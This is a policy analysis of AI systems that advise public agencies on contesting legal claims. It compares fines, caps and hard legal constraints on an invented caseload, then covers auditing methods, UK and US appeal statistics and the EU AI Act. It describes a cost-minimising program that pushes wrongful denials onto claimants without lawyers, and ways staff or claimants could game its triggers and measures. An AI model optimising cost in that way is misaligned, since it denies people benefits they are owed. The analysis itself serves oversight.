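Referring too many cases to lawyers is expensive, and O'Keefe and colleagues warn in their workshop report that consulting a human lawyer on every legal question would make AI agents much less efficient. An agency with 50,000 appeals a year that referred one in ten, at an hour each, would need about three full-time lawyers. That seems affordable, though referring half the appeals would not be.

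The lawyer's answer may then decide thousands of claims. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) raise a similar worry about judges, because one judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following system at once. They suggest using randomly chosen panels of judges. An agency could require a second lawyer to agree before the program applies an answer to more than 100 people.

Repeated concessions need a different trigger, because each may look correct on its own. The agency with the unlawful formula quietly paid £1,500 each to the ten people a year who sued with a good lawyer. If three concessions on the same legal point within a year triggered a policy review, the review would begin after about four months, when the agency had paid £4,500. A senior official would then have to correct everyone's payments or defend the formula in court.

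Staff could get around the trigger by recording the three concessions as "goodwill", "hardship" and "late evidence". That would be harder if the software grouped cases by the argument in the claimant's own papers.

### Results on the invented caseload

The rows for the fines and the cap assume that the program can identify which claims are owed. The costs exclude the imaginary fines and the lawyers' time spent on reviews.

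| Design | Expected cost | Owed claims left unpaid | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5,000 fine | £487,000 | 27 | The fine is too small to change the advice |
| £9,000 fine | £742,000 | 0 | Contesting larger debts still pays |
| 10% cap | £691,000 | 5 or 6 | All the wrongs fall on people without lawyers |
| Hard constraint, 90% accurate classifier | £742,300 | 3 | The classifier misses claims with poor evidence |
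| Rule based on prospects | £487,000 | 27 | A weak presentation looks like a weak claim |
| Minimum cost, with settlements limited to lawful awards | £487,000 | 27 | The agency contests instead of settling |
| Hard constraint plus a test case for type D | £724,300 | 3 | Too many referrals, or disguised concessions |

### When the law is unclear

A lawyer might object that what is "owed" is often a matter of opinion. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of research on designing AI to follow legal rules and methods, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) accept that law is often ambiguous and contested, but answer that any instructions in ordinary language have this problem, including the principles that AI companies write for their models. Law at least has ways to deal with it, such as precedent, rules of interpretation and courts that can settle disputes.

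A program that minimizes cost still has to address the legal question, because it needs p, the chance of losing, and p depends on how a tribunal will read the same unclear statute. The question is then hidden in a probability, where nobody is likely to argue about it.

The sceptic is right that some cases have no settled answer, and a program forced to say "owed" or "not owed" would make one up. But only ten of the 100 cases in the hypothetical caseload are like this, and even if half the cases in a real caseload were, the agency could still apply the constraint to the other half.

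The builders need a way to recognize unclear cases. The workshop report discusses whether a law-following system should read statutes by their wording or by their purpose. Suppose a benefit is for people who "live alone", and a disabled man has a live-in nurse. He doesn't qualify under the wording, but he may well qualify under the purpose. The program can apply both readings to every claim. If they give the same result, the choice between them doesn't matter for that claimant. If they differ, a lawyer should decide.

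### Who decides what is owed

The program needs a source for what the law is, and the agency has an interest in the answer. If the agency's own guidance is the only source, a hard constraint to follow the law will enforce the council's savings limit even if the limit is unlawful. The program should therefore check guidance against the statute and court rulings, and report any conflict.

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a law-following AI could refuse to follow an interpretation that the US president had issued for the whole executive branch. A recommender can avoid that confrontation because it only advises. It can tell the lawyer that the minister's guidance appears to contradict section 12 of the statute, and keep a record that it did so.

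The agency already decides what it owes whenever it grants or refuses a claim, and a tribunal can correct that decision. The constraint keeps this arrangement and only requires the agency to decide again before it litigates. The agency should normally pay if it finds that the claim is owed, but a contrary finding should never stop the claimant from reaching the tribunal.

The lawyer also needs the program's reasons. The workshop report describes "argument graphs", which link each conclusion in a legal argument to the points that support it. For rural maternity pay, such a graph would list the conditions for the benefit and the document that proves each one. A lawyer could then see that only proof of farm work was missing, and ask for it.

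### Finite budgets

Paying every owed claim in the invented caseload costs £255,000 more than the cheapest policy, and an agency may not have that money.

If so, the legislature can openly raise the budget or reduce the benefit for everyone. An agency that stays within budget by contesting type B has also cut the benefit, but only for people who can't defend themselves. Cost can still properly help decide among lawful options, such as which appeal should be the test case, whether to hold a hearing by video, and how much effort to spend checking a £50 claim.

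Some schemes have a fixed budget. If a council has £100,000 for hardship grants and 30 eligible people each apply for £5,000, it can pay only 20 of them. Each applicant is entitled to a fair decision under the published criteria, but not to a grant. A rule to pay everyone would be impossible to follow, but ranking the objectives would work, with the criteria first and administrative cost second.

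Legal checks also cost money, and Kolt and colleagues discuss the fear that they will burden useful AI. They reply that the checks may pay for themselves by reducing legal liability, though this is an empirical question. For a benefits agency, the saving would depend on how many people wrongly refused benefits sue.

### Weak claims

An agency known for conceding may attract claims from people who are owed nothing. With the 90% accurate classifier, someone with a type C claim has a 10% chance of being paid immediately and, if she is refused and persists, a 10% chance of winning at the tribunal. Her overall chance of being paid is 19%, compared with 10% if the agency contested every such claim. Each extra claim of this type costs the agency an expected £3,160 instead of £2,400.

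The increase comes entirely from the classifier's mistakes, since a program that recognized every unfounded claim would give these people nothing extra. A cost-minimizing agency can be easier to exploit, because it pays small unfounded claims whenever a hearing would cost more.

Imitation is a more serious worry. If certain phrases lead the classifier to mark a claim as owed, advisers and chatbots will soon include them in claimants' letters. The classifier should therefore rely on evidence the agency can verify, such as payslips and medical records, and give little weight to how well claimants tell their stories, which would also help honest people who write badly.

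### Too much obedience

A program can also follow the law too strictly. Kolt and colleagues point out that complete compliance is sometimes unjust, and the workshop report warns that automated enforcement could give rarely used rules effects that legislators never intended. Suppose an agency has always accepted appeals that arrive a day late. A program told to apply every rule might advise contesting these appeals, and strong claims would fail because the mail was slow.

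The constraint should therefore require the agency to pay what it legally owes, while leaving it free to waive defences that the law permits. If the statute allows late appeals for good reason, the agency can lawfully accept one or object to it. It needs a consistent policy on when to object, so that a claimant's outcome doesn't depend on which official handles the case.

### Matching the design to the case

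No single design suits everything that a public body has to defend. A sensible recommender would first sort the claims:

| Kind of case | Suitable design |
|---|---|
| Fixed benefit, with the facts in the agency's records | Hard constraint |
| Disputed or missing facts | Gather the evidence, then forecast a hearing with good lawyers on both sides |
| Several lawful amounts | Offer the most likely one |
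| Unsettled law | Refer it to a lawyer and bring a test case |
| Injury claim with no fixed price | Settle for the expected award, with no discount for the claimant's urgency |
| Grants from a fixed pot | Rank the published criteria above cost |

The hardest cases to classify are those whose records seem complete but are not. A type B claimant's file may contain every form the agency asked for and still lack a letter that would win her case. The program should treat such a claim as having missing facts until someone has asked her, in plain language, whether she has anything else.

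Penalties are still useful for preferences, and Ramirez and colleagues recommend them for that purpose. An agency might add a £10 penalty to the program's objective for each day that a claimant waits. If £100 of overtime would bring a payment forward by 25 days, the program would recommend the overtime. A mistake in the £10 figure would make some people wait a little longer, but nobody would lose money they are legally entitled to.

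A cap on wrongly contested claims works best as an alarm outside the program's objective, so that the program isn't rewarded for contesting valid claims up to the limit. The agency could suspend the program's advice to contest if independent checks found that more than 2% of the claims the agency contested against people without lawyers should have been paid.

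## How to test whether the advice is lawful

Suppose an alarm is set to go off when the agency should have paid more than 2% of the claims it contests. To estimate that percentage, someone has to review a sample of those claims and record which ones the agency owed. The agency's own opinion isn't enough, because the AI and the officials who supervise it may share the same mistake. Rulings aren't enough either, because they leave out everyone who gave up before a hearing.

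### Where the labels can come from

The simplest method is to pick contested files at random and have lawyers from outside the agency review them. The reviewers should not see the recommender's advice, the agency's decision or the result, since each would suggest an answer. The sample should also include some claims the agency conceded. Otherwise the reviewers would know that the agency had contested every claim in the sample, and the review would miss payments to people the agency owed nothing.

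If two lawyers each spend three hours on a file at £100 an hour, the review costs £600. Its main weakness is that a type B file may lack the document that would prove the claim, so a careful lawyer could well agree with the agency. Under the cheapest policy for the invented caseload, the agency contests 70 claims, including 30 that it owes, and a review of the papers could miss most of those 30.

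An investigator can look for the missing document. She telephones the claimant, asks the doctor for records and gives the completed file to an independent lawyer. This might cost £2,500 per claim, including a medical report, but it is the best way to find out what the agency owed to people who abandoned their appeals. Some of them will have died, moved or lost interest. If investigators look for 200 people, reach 120 and find that the agency owed 48 of them, the rate is 40% among those they reached, but it could be anywhere from 24% to 64% among all 200. (The agency should pay the 48, and the prospect of payment ought to persuade more people to reply.)

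The reasons judges give for overturning decisions are easier to obtain, because they already exist. A defeat alone doesn't show that the agency should have conceded, since the claimant may have produced a new document at the hearing. The judge's reasons can show whether that happened or whether the agency misread the statute or overlooked evidence it already had. Software can now analyse rulings in bulk. Stiglitz (2026) used language models to study about 500,000 published American cases, after legal experts had spent months annotating examples.

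But these reasons cover only the hearings the agency lost, so an analyst can't use them to identify type B claimants whom the tribunal wrongly rejected. They also depend on the judge. *Reviewing Administrative Review* reports that outcomes in American disability hearings depend more on which judge gets the case than on how strong it is. An analyst can average over many judges, but the label on any single claim remains doubtful.

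File review and investigation work best together. Suppose lawyers review 457 contested files and find that the agency owed 23 of the claims, or 5%. Investigators then examine a random 60 of the other 434 and find that the agency owed six of those. If the same share of all 434 was owed, the agency owed about 66 of the 457 claims, or nearly 15%. With only 60 investigations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 24%, but even 9% is almost double the rate from file review alone.

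### How many files to read

The number of files depends mainly on how precise the answer has to be:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Here p is the expected rate of wrongly contested claims and m is the margin of error. Using 1.96 means that about 95 in 100 such samples will give a rate within the margin of the true one. For an expected rate of 5% and a margin of two percentage points, n is 457 files. A margin of three points requires 203 files, and one point requires 1,825.

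The agency's size has little effect on the number of files to review unless the agency is small. An agency that contested 2,000 claims would need to review 372 files instead of 457. For an agency with 50,000 appeals a year, reviewing 457 files and investigating 60 of them would cost about £424,000, or £8.50 per appeal.

An alarm can work with fewer files, because it only has to distinguish a tolerable rate from a bad one. Suppose the auditor reads 200 contested files and raises the alarm if the agency owed eight or more of the claims. The alarm would go off by chance in about 5% of samples if the true rate were 2%, and in 79% of samples if it were 5%. An auditor who finds no owed claims in 59 files can be fairly confident that the rate is below 5%.

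These figures apply to each group the auditor wants to check. If half the people in a sample of 457 had no lawyer, the margin for that half is almost three points, so an auditor mainly worried about type B should deliberately sample more files from people without lawyers.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers are right. If they wrongly mark 3% of files as owed, an agency that never contested an owed claim would appear to have a 3% error rate and could set off an alarm set at 2%. The auditor can measure the reviewers' error rate by slipping in some files whose answer is already certain, and can ask a third lawyer to decide when the first two disagree.

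Anyone who publishes a rate should state what it is a share of. With the 90% accurate classifier, the agency contests six of the 60 claims it owes, which is 10%. But those six are 18% of the 33 claims it contests outside type D. The 5% in the sample-size calculation is a share of contested claims.

### Two figures from the Home Office

In each of two recent years, the Home Office classed as incorrect only 6% of its own asylum decisions that it checked for quality, according to *A quick one from me on the stats*. Judges allowed 39% of the asylum appeals they decided in July to September 2025. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that the department overlooks most of its mistakes.

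The 6% comes from table ADQ_01A in the department's transparency data, which a minister identified in an answer carried by Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). The 39% comes from the Ministry of Justice's tribunal statistics, and the rate was the same in April to June 2026.

Home Office reviewers aim to sample 2% of decisions, down from an earlier target of 3.5%, and give each a score from 1 to 5. Tuckett calculated the results for 3,040 decisions by the main adult teams in the year to October 2025:

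| Score | Meaning | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Few or no minor errors | 39% |
| 2 | More minor errors | 15% |
| 3 | At least one significant error | 23% |
| 4 | At least one "fail" error, but the outcome is probably correct | 18% |
| 5 | At least one "fail" error, and the outcome is probably wrong or the error concerns a special policy such as safeguarding | 6% |

The department counts decisions scored 1 to 4 as correct. But it defines a fail error as one that makes the outcome unreliable, and 24% of the decisions contained one. The reviewers thought that about three-quarters of those were probably right anyway.

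The quality scores cover both grants and refusals, whereas judges see only the refusals that people appealed and the department did not withdraw. Judges may also have new evidence, because the asylum appeals that ended in July to September 2025 had taken 60 weeks on average. Most of those refusals therefore dated from 2024 or earlier, but the gap remains when both figures cover the same twelve months. From April 2024 to March 2025, reviewers gave 7% of decisions the worst score, while judges allowed 45% of the asylum appeals they decided (5,508 of 12,139), according to the monthly counts in Parallel Parliament's *Immigration*.

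The choice of cases may not explain the whole difference. Suppose the department makes 1,000 decisions, half of them refusals, and 60 of the 1,000 are wrong. Suppose also, in the department's favour, that all 60 are refusals and that every one reaches a judge. Most people who are refused asylum appeal, according to the National Audit Office's *An analysis of the asylum system*. If 400 of the 500 appeal, and judges decide 49% of the appeals and allow 39% of those, as in July to September 2025, 76 people win. That is more than 60, even without counting anyone whose refusal the department withdrew. The choice of cases could explain the whole gap only if fewer than about 315 people appealed. Otherwise, some of the gap must come from new evidence, changed circumstances, mistakes by judges or lenient reviewers.

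Some evidence suggests that the reviewers are lenient. A separate Home Office unit re-examines a limited number of refusals before the appeal hearing. Tuckett found that 74% of the refusals it withdrew in 2024 were wrong or partly flawed. Senior caseworkers who checked the work of the specialists who do the reviewing rated only 38% of it satisfactory for decisions.

Internal checks don't always find low error rates, though. In August and September 2025, another Home Office team examined 47 grants of asylum and concluded that 37 were likely to be incorrect because there was too little evidence to decide. The sample was small, and a lack of evidence on file doesn't show that the person is not a refugee. But the same department's error rates were 6% and 79%, depending on who checked and which files they read.

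Even the share of unsatisfactory decisions is uncertain. The Home Office's analysis for the year to October 2025 implies 38%, but the inspectors got 46% and could not reconcile the two figures. AIDA's *Regular procedure* reports that the National Audit Office found significant or fail errors in 42% of sampled decisions in the year to May 2025.

A fairer measure follows the same people from the first decision to the final outcome. *How many people are granted asylum in the UK?* shows that, for each year of claim from 2007 to 2022, the share of asylum seekers granted protection or other leave was 8 to 29 percentage points higher after appeals and reconsiderations than at the first decision. The later figure includes people who succeeded after a withdrawal, but not those who were wrongly refused and never challenged the decision. To find them, independent lawyers would have to review a random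 sample of refusals.

### Social security appeals in the United States

The US Social Security Administration has a formal procedure to decide when to stop defending a case. A claimant who is refused disability benefits can have a hearing before one of the agency's administrative law judges, then go to its Appeals Council, then sue in a federal district court. If the government's lawyers doubt that they can defend the decision, they ask the Appeals Council to consider a voluntary remand, which means asking the court to send the case back for further action. An analyst reviews the file and writes a recommendation, according to the Social Security Administration's *Request for Voluntary Remand* (2023). The Council can refuse the request and order the lawyers to continue the defence.

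*Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* (Gelbach and Marcus, 2018) reports that the Social Security Administration asks for a remand in about 15% of the cases that people take to court. It does this only when its lawyer and the Appeals Council both conclude that the lawyer can't defend the decision as consistent with the agency's own policies and view of the law. This is a better test of lawfulness than the chance of winning, because it doesn't depend on who represents the claimant. But the agency is still judging its own decisions, and the Council had already let each of these stand.

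Courts often find fault with decisions that an agency's lawyers presumably thought defensible. According to Wiki Law School's *Social Security/Judicial Review of Agency Decisions*, courts disposed of about 18,000 social security appeals in 2016. They upheld the agency's decision in 42%, dismissed 8% on procedural grounds and sent at least 50% back to the agency, including 15% that the agency had asked to have back. When the agency defended its decision and the court reached the merits, the agency lost about 45% of the time.

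A court can return a case to the agency without finding that the claimant is owed money. Courts ordered the agency to pay in only 2% of the 2016 cases. In most of the others, the agency had to reconsider the claim, perhaps because its judge had ignored a doctor's report or given poor reasons, and could still deny it.

Court decisions are also a skewed sample. Only about 3% of the administrative law judges' decisions reach a federal court, and the government can't appeal, so federal judges see only refusals. A claim may therefore look strong to a federal judge even if it looks weak to an administrative law judge, who hears hundreds a year. But administrative law judges spend only about two and a half hours on each case, and federal judges can spend longer. In 2007, the agency's chief judge admitted that courts returned most cases because the decisions broke the agency's own policy. Gelbach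 and Marcus conclude that federal judges can probably identify flawed decisions fairly accurately.

Outcomes still depend heavily on the court. Research for a federal advisory body found that judges in Brooklyn had recently sent about 70% of these cases back to the agency, while those in Little Rock had sent back 20%. Part of the reason may be that the agency's decisions are worse in some places than in others. An auditor who used remands as labels would need to compare courts before blaming a local office.

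Gelbach and Marcus think courts are most useful for finding recurring problems, such as a guidance document that distorts many refusals. Courts could also find recurring problems in an AI program's advice. If judges return 30 cases for the same reason, the agency should check for that reason in all the files where the program advised contesting, including those of people who never sued.

### Whether the government's position was "substantially justified"

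American law also has a test for whether the government was reasonable to contest a case. Under the Equal Access to Justice Act, someone who wins against the federal government can recover her lawyer's fees unless the government shows that its position was "substantially justified". In *Pierce v. Underwood* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a position meets this standard if a reasonable person could think it correct in law and fact. The test covers the agency's original decision as well as its defence in court.

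This would be a fairer label than winning or losing for type D, because an agency can defend an unsettled point reasonably and still lose. It would not cover type B claimants who lose, since a court considers fees only when the claimant wins and asks for them.

In social security cases, fee awards do little to separate good defences from bad ones. Claimants receive fees in almost every case that they win or that a court returns to the Social Security Administration, according to *EAJA Awards For 2025* (2026). If the agency agrees to pay the fees, no judge has to rule on whether its position was justified. Fee awards are more useful as a rough guide to how often claimants succeed. The 8,447 awards against the agency in 2025, worth $53.2 million, suggest that courts still return or reverse thousands of its decisions a year.

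The wording of the test may matter more than the awards. For each file, independent reviewers could answer whether the agency owed the claim, and whether a reasonable lawyer would have contested it given the evidence the agency held or could easily have obtained. Both answers would be yes if the agency owed money to a man whose neighbours honestly disagreed about how far he could walk. If the agency owed a woman money but fought her claim instead of asking her doctor for a report, the second answer would be no. The second answer shows whether the recommender gave bad advice or the facts were hard to establish.

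### Measures to read together

One number would soon become a target, so an auditor should publish several that are difficult to improve at the same time:

| Measure | How to calculate it | How staff could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Owed claims contested | Independent review of random files, with some full investigations | Keep helpful documents off the file |
| Late withdrawals | Share of refusals that the agency withdraws in the last four weeks before a hearing, and what it decides next | Withdraw five weeks before, or fight a hopeless case |
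| Abandoned claims | Share of claimants who drop out, with and without a lawyer | Record them as "resolved", or settle for a token sum |
| Settlements against likely awards | Sum paid, divided by the most likely award if both sides had all the evidence and good lawyers | Lower the estimate of the award |
| Repeated concessions | Number of concessions on each legal point, and how many other people it affects | Split one point between several labels |

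Some of these tricks would show up elsewhere in the table. If the agency paid every type B claimant £500 to settle, nobody would abandon a claim, but the settlements would be worth 5% of what it owed. If it stopped withdrawing late and fought those cases instead, the reviewers would find more owed claims among the contested files. Keeping documents off the file is harder to detect, so some claims need a full investigation.

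Withdrawing a decision early can spare the claimant months of waiting. Bolt found that in late 2019 the Home Office was withdrawing about 40% of the decisions that people sent to its reconsideration inbox. He also warned that people without lawyers might not know the inbox existed. The share of completed asylum appeals that ended in a withdrawal rose from 17% in the first quarter of 2025 to 42% in the last, according to ECRE's *AIDA country report on the United Kingdom*. In the vast majority of those appeals, the Home Office had withdrawn its refusal so it could either grant permission to stay or decide the case again.

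These figures can change because of how cases are defined, even if nobody is gaming them. The benefits tribunal could previously count a case withdrawn on the day of the hearing as ending before the hearing, but now counts it as ending at the hearing. In the immigration tribunal, 17% of the appeals that ended in April to June 2026 ended because nobody had paid the fee, up from 9% a year earlier. Some of the people appealing may have had good claims that they could not afford to pursue, so a count of abandoned claims should include these appeals.

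### Legal privilege and outside auditors

An agency may refuse to show an auditor its AI's advice because the advice is legally privileged. This refusal is reasonable while a case is ongoing. If the claimant learned that the AI estimated her chance of winning at 90%, the agency would lose most of its bargaining power, and its lawyers might stop recording their doubts.

Much of an audit can be done without the privileged material. An auditor can work out whether the agency owed the claim from the application, the medical evidence and the statute. The auditor then needs to know only whether the program advised contesting, settling or conceding, and can wait until the case has ended to learn this. But to find out why the program gave the wrong advice, someone has to see its forecasts and reasons.

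The privilege belongs to the agency, which can choose to share the papers. In England, it can usually show them to an auditor in confidence, for the audit only, and still withhold them from opponents. Most US federal appeals courts are stricter, and an agency there could lose the privilege against everyone by showing the papers to one outsider. A statute that gave the auditor access and preserved the privilege would remove the risk. If the agency's lawyers commissioned the audit, they might claim privilege over the results too, so the audit's terms should require publication of the totals.

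Outside bodies can scrutinise government work even when it is confidential. EIN's *UNHCR publishes audit of Home Office asylum interviews, calls for improvements* reports that the UN refugee agency published a 92-page audit of the interviews in March 2026. These interviews contain details at least as sensitive as those in a benefits file.

### Whether the EU's AI Act applies

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on AI systems with listed high-risk uses. These include systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A recommender that assesses whether a benefit is owed probably falls within this category. If a system only forecasts the chance of winning, its builders could argue that it assesses litigation risk rather than eligibility. That argument looks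 weak when the forecast determines whether someone gets her benefit, and accepting it would perversely exempt the less careful design from the extra duties.

Another entry covers AI that helps courts research and apply the law, including similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. This would not normally apply to a government department's lawyers, because they are not a court. It might cover a mediation platform like Brazil's Pacifica if the platform operated in the EU. The list also includes systems that help authorities examine asylum applications and related complaints. An ordinary injury claim against a public hospital appears to fall outside all three entries.

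Some systems on the list can avoid the high-risk rules, for example if they only perform a narrow procedural task. That exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, and using personal data to predict which claimants will give up looks like profiling.

The Act's high-risk duties include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and appropriate levels of accuracy. They were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses on this list. The Act sets no limit on how many claims an agency may contest when it owes them, and for these uses the provider generally checks its own compliance. An agency could therefore meet every formal requirement without an independent lawyer reading any of its files.
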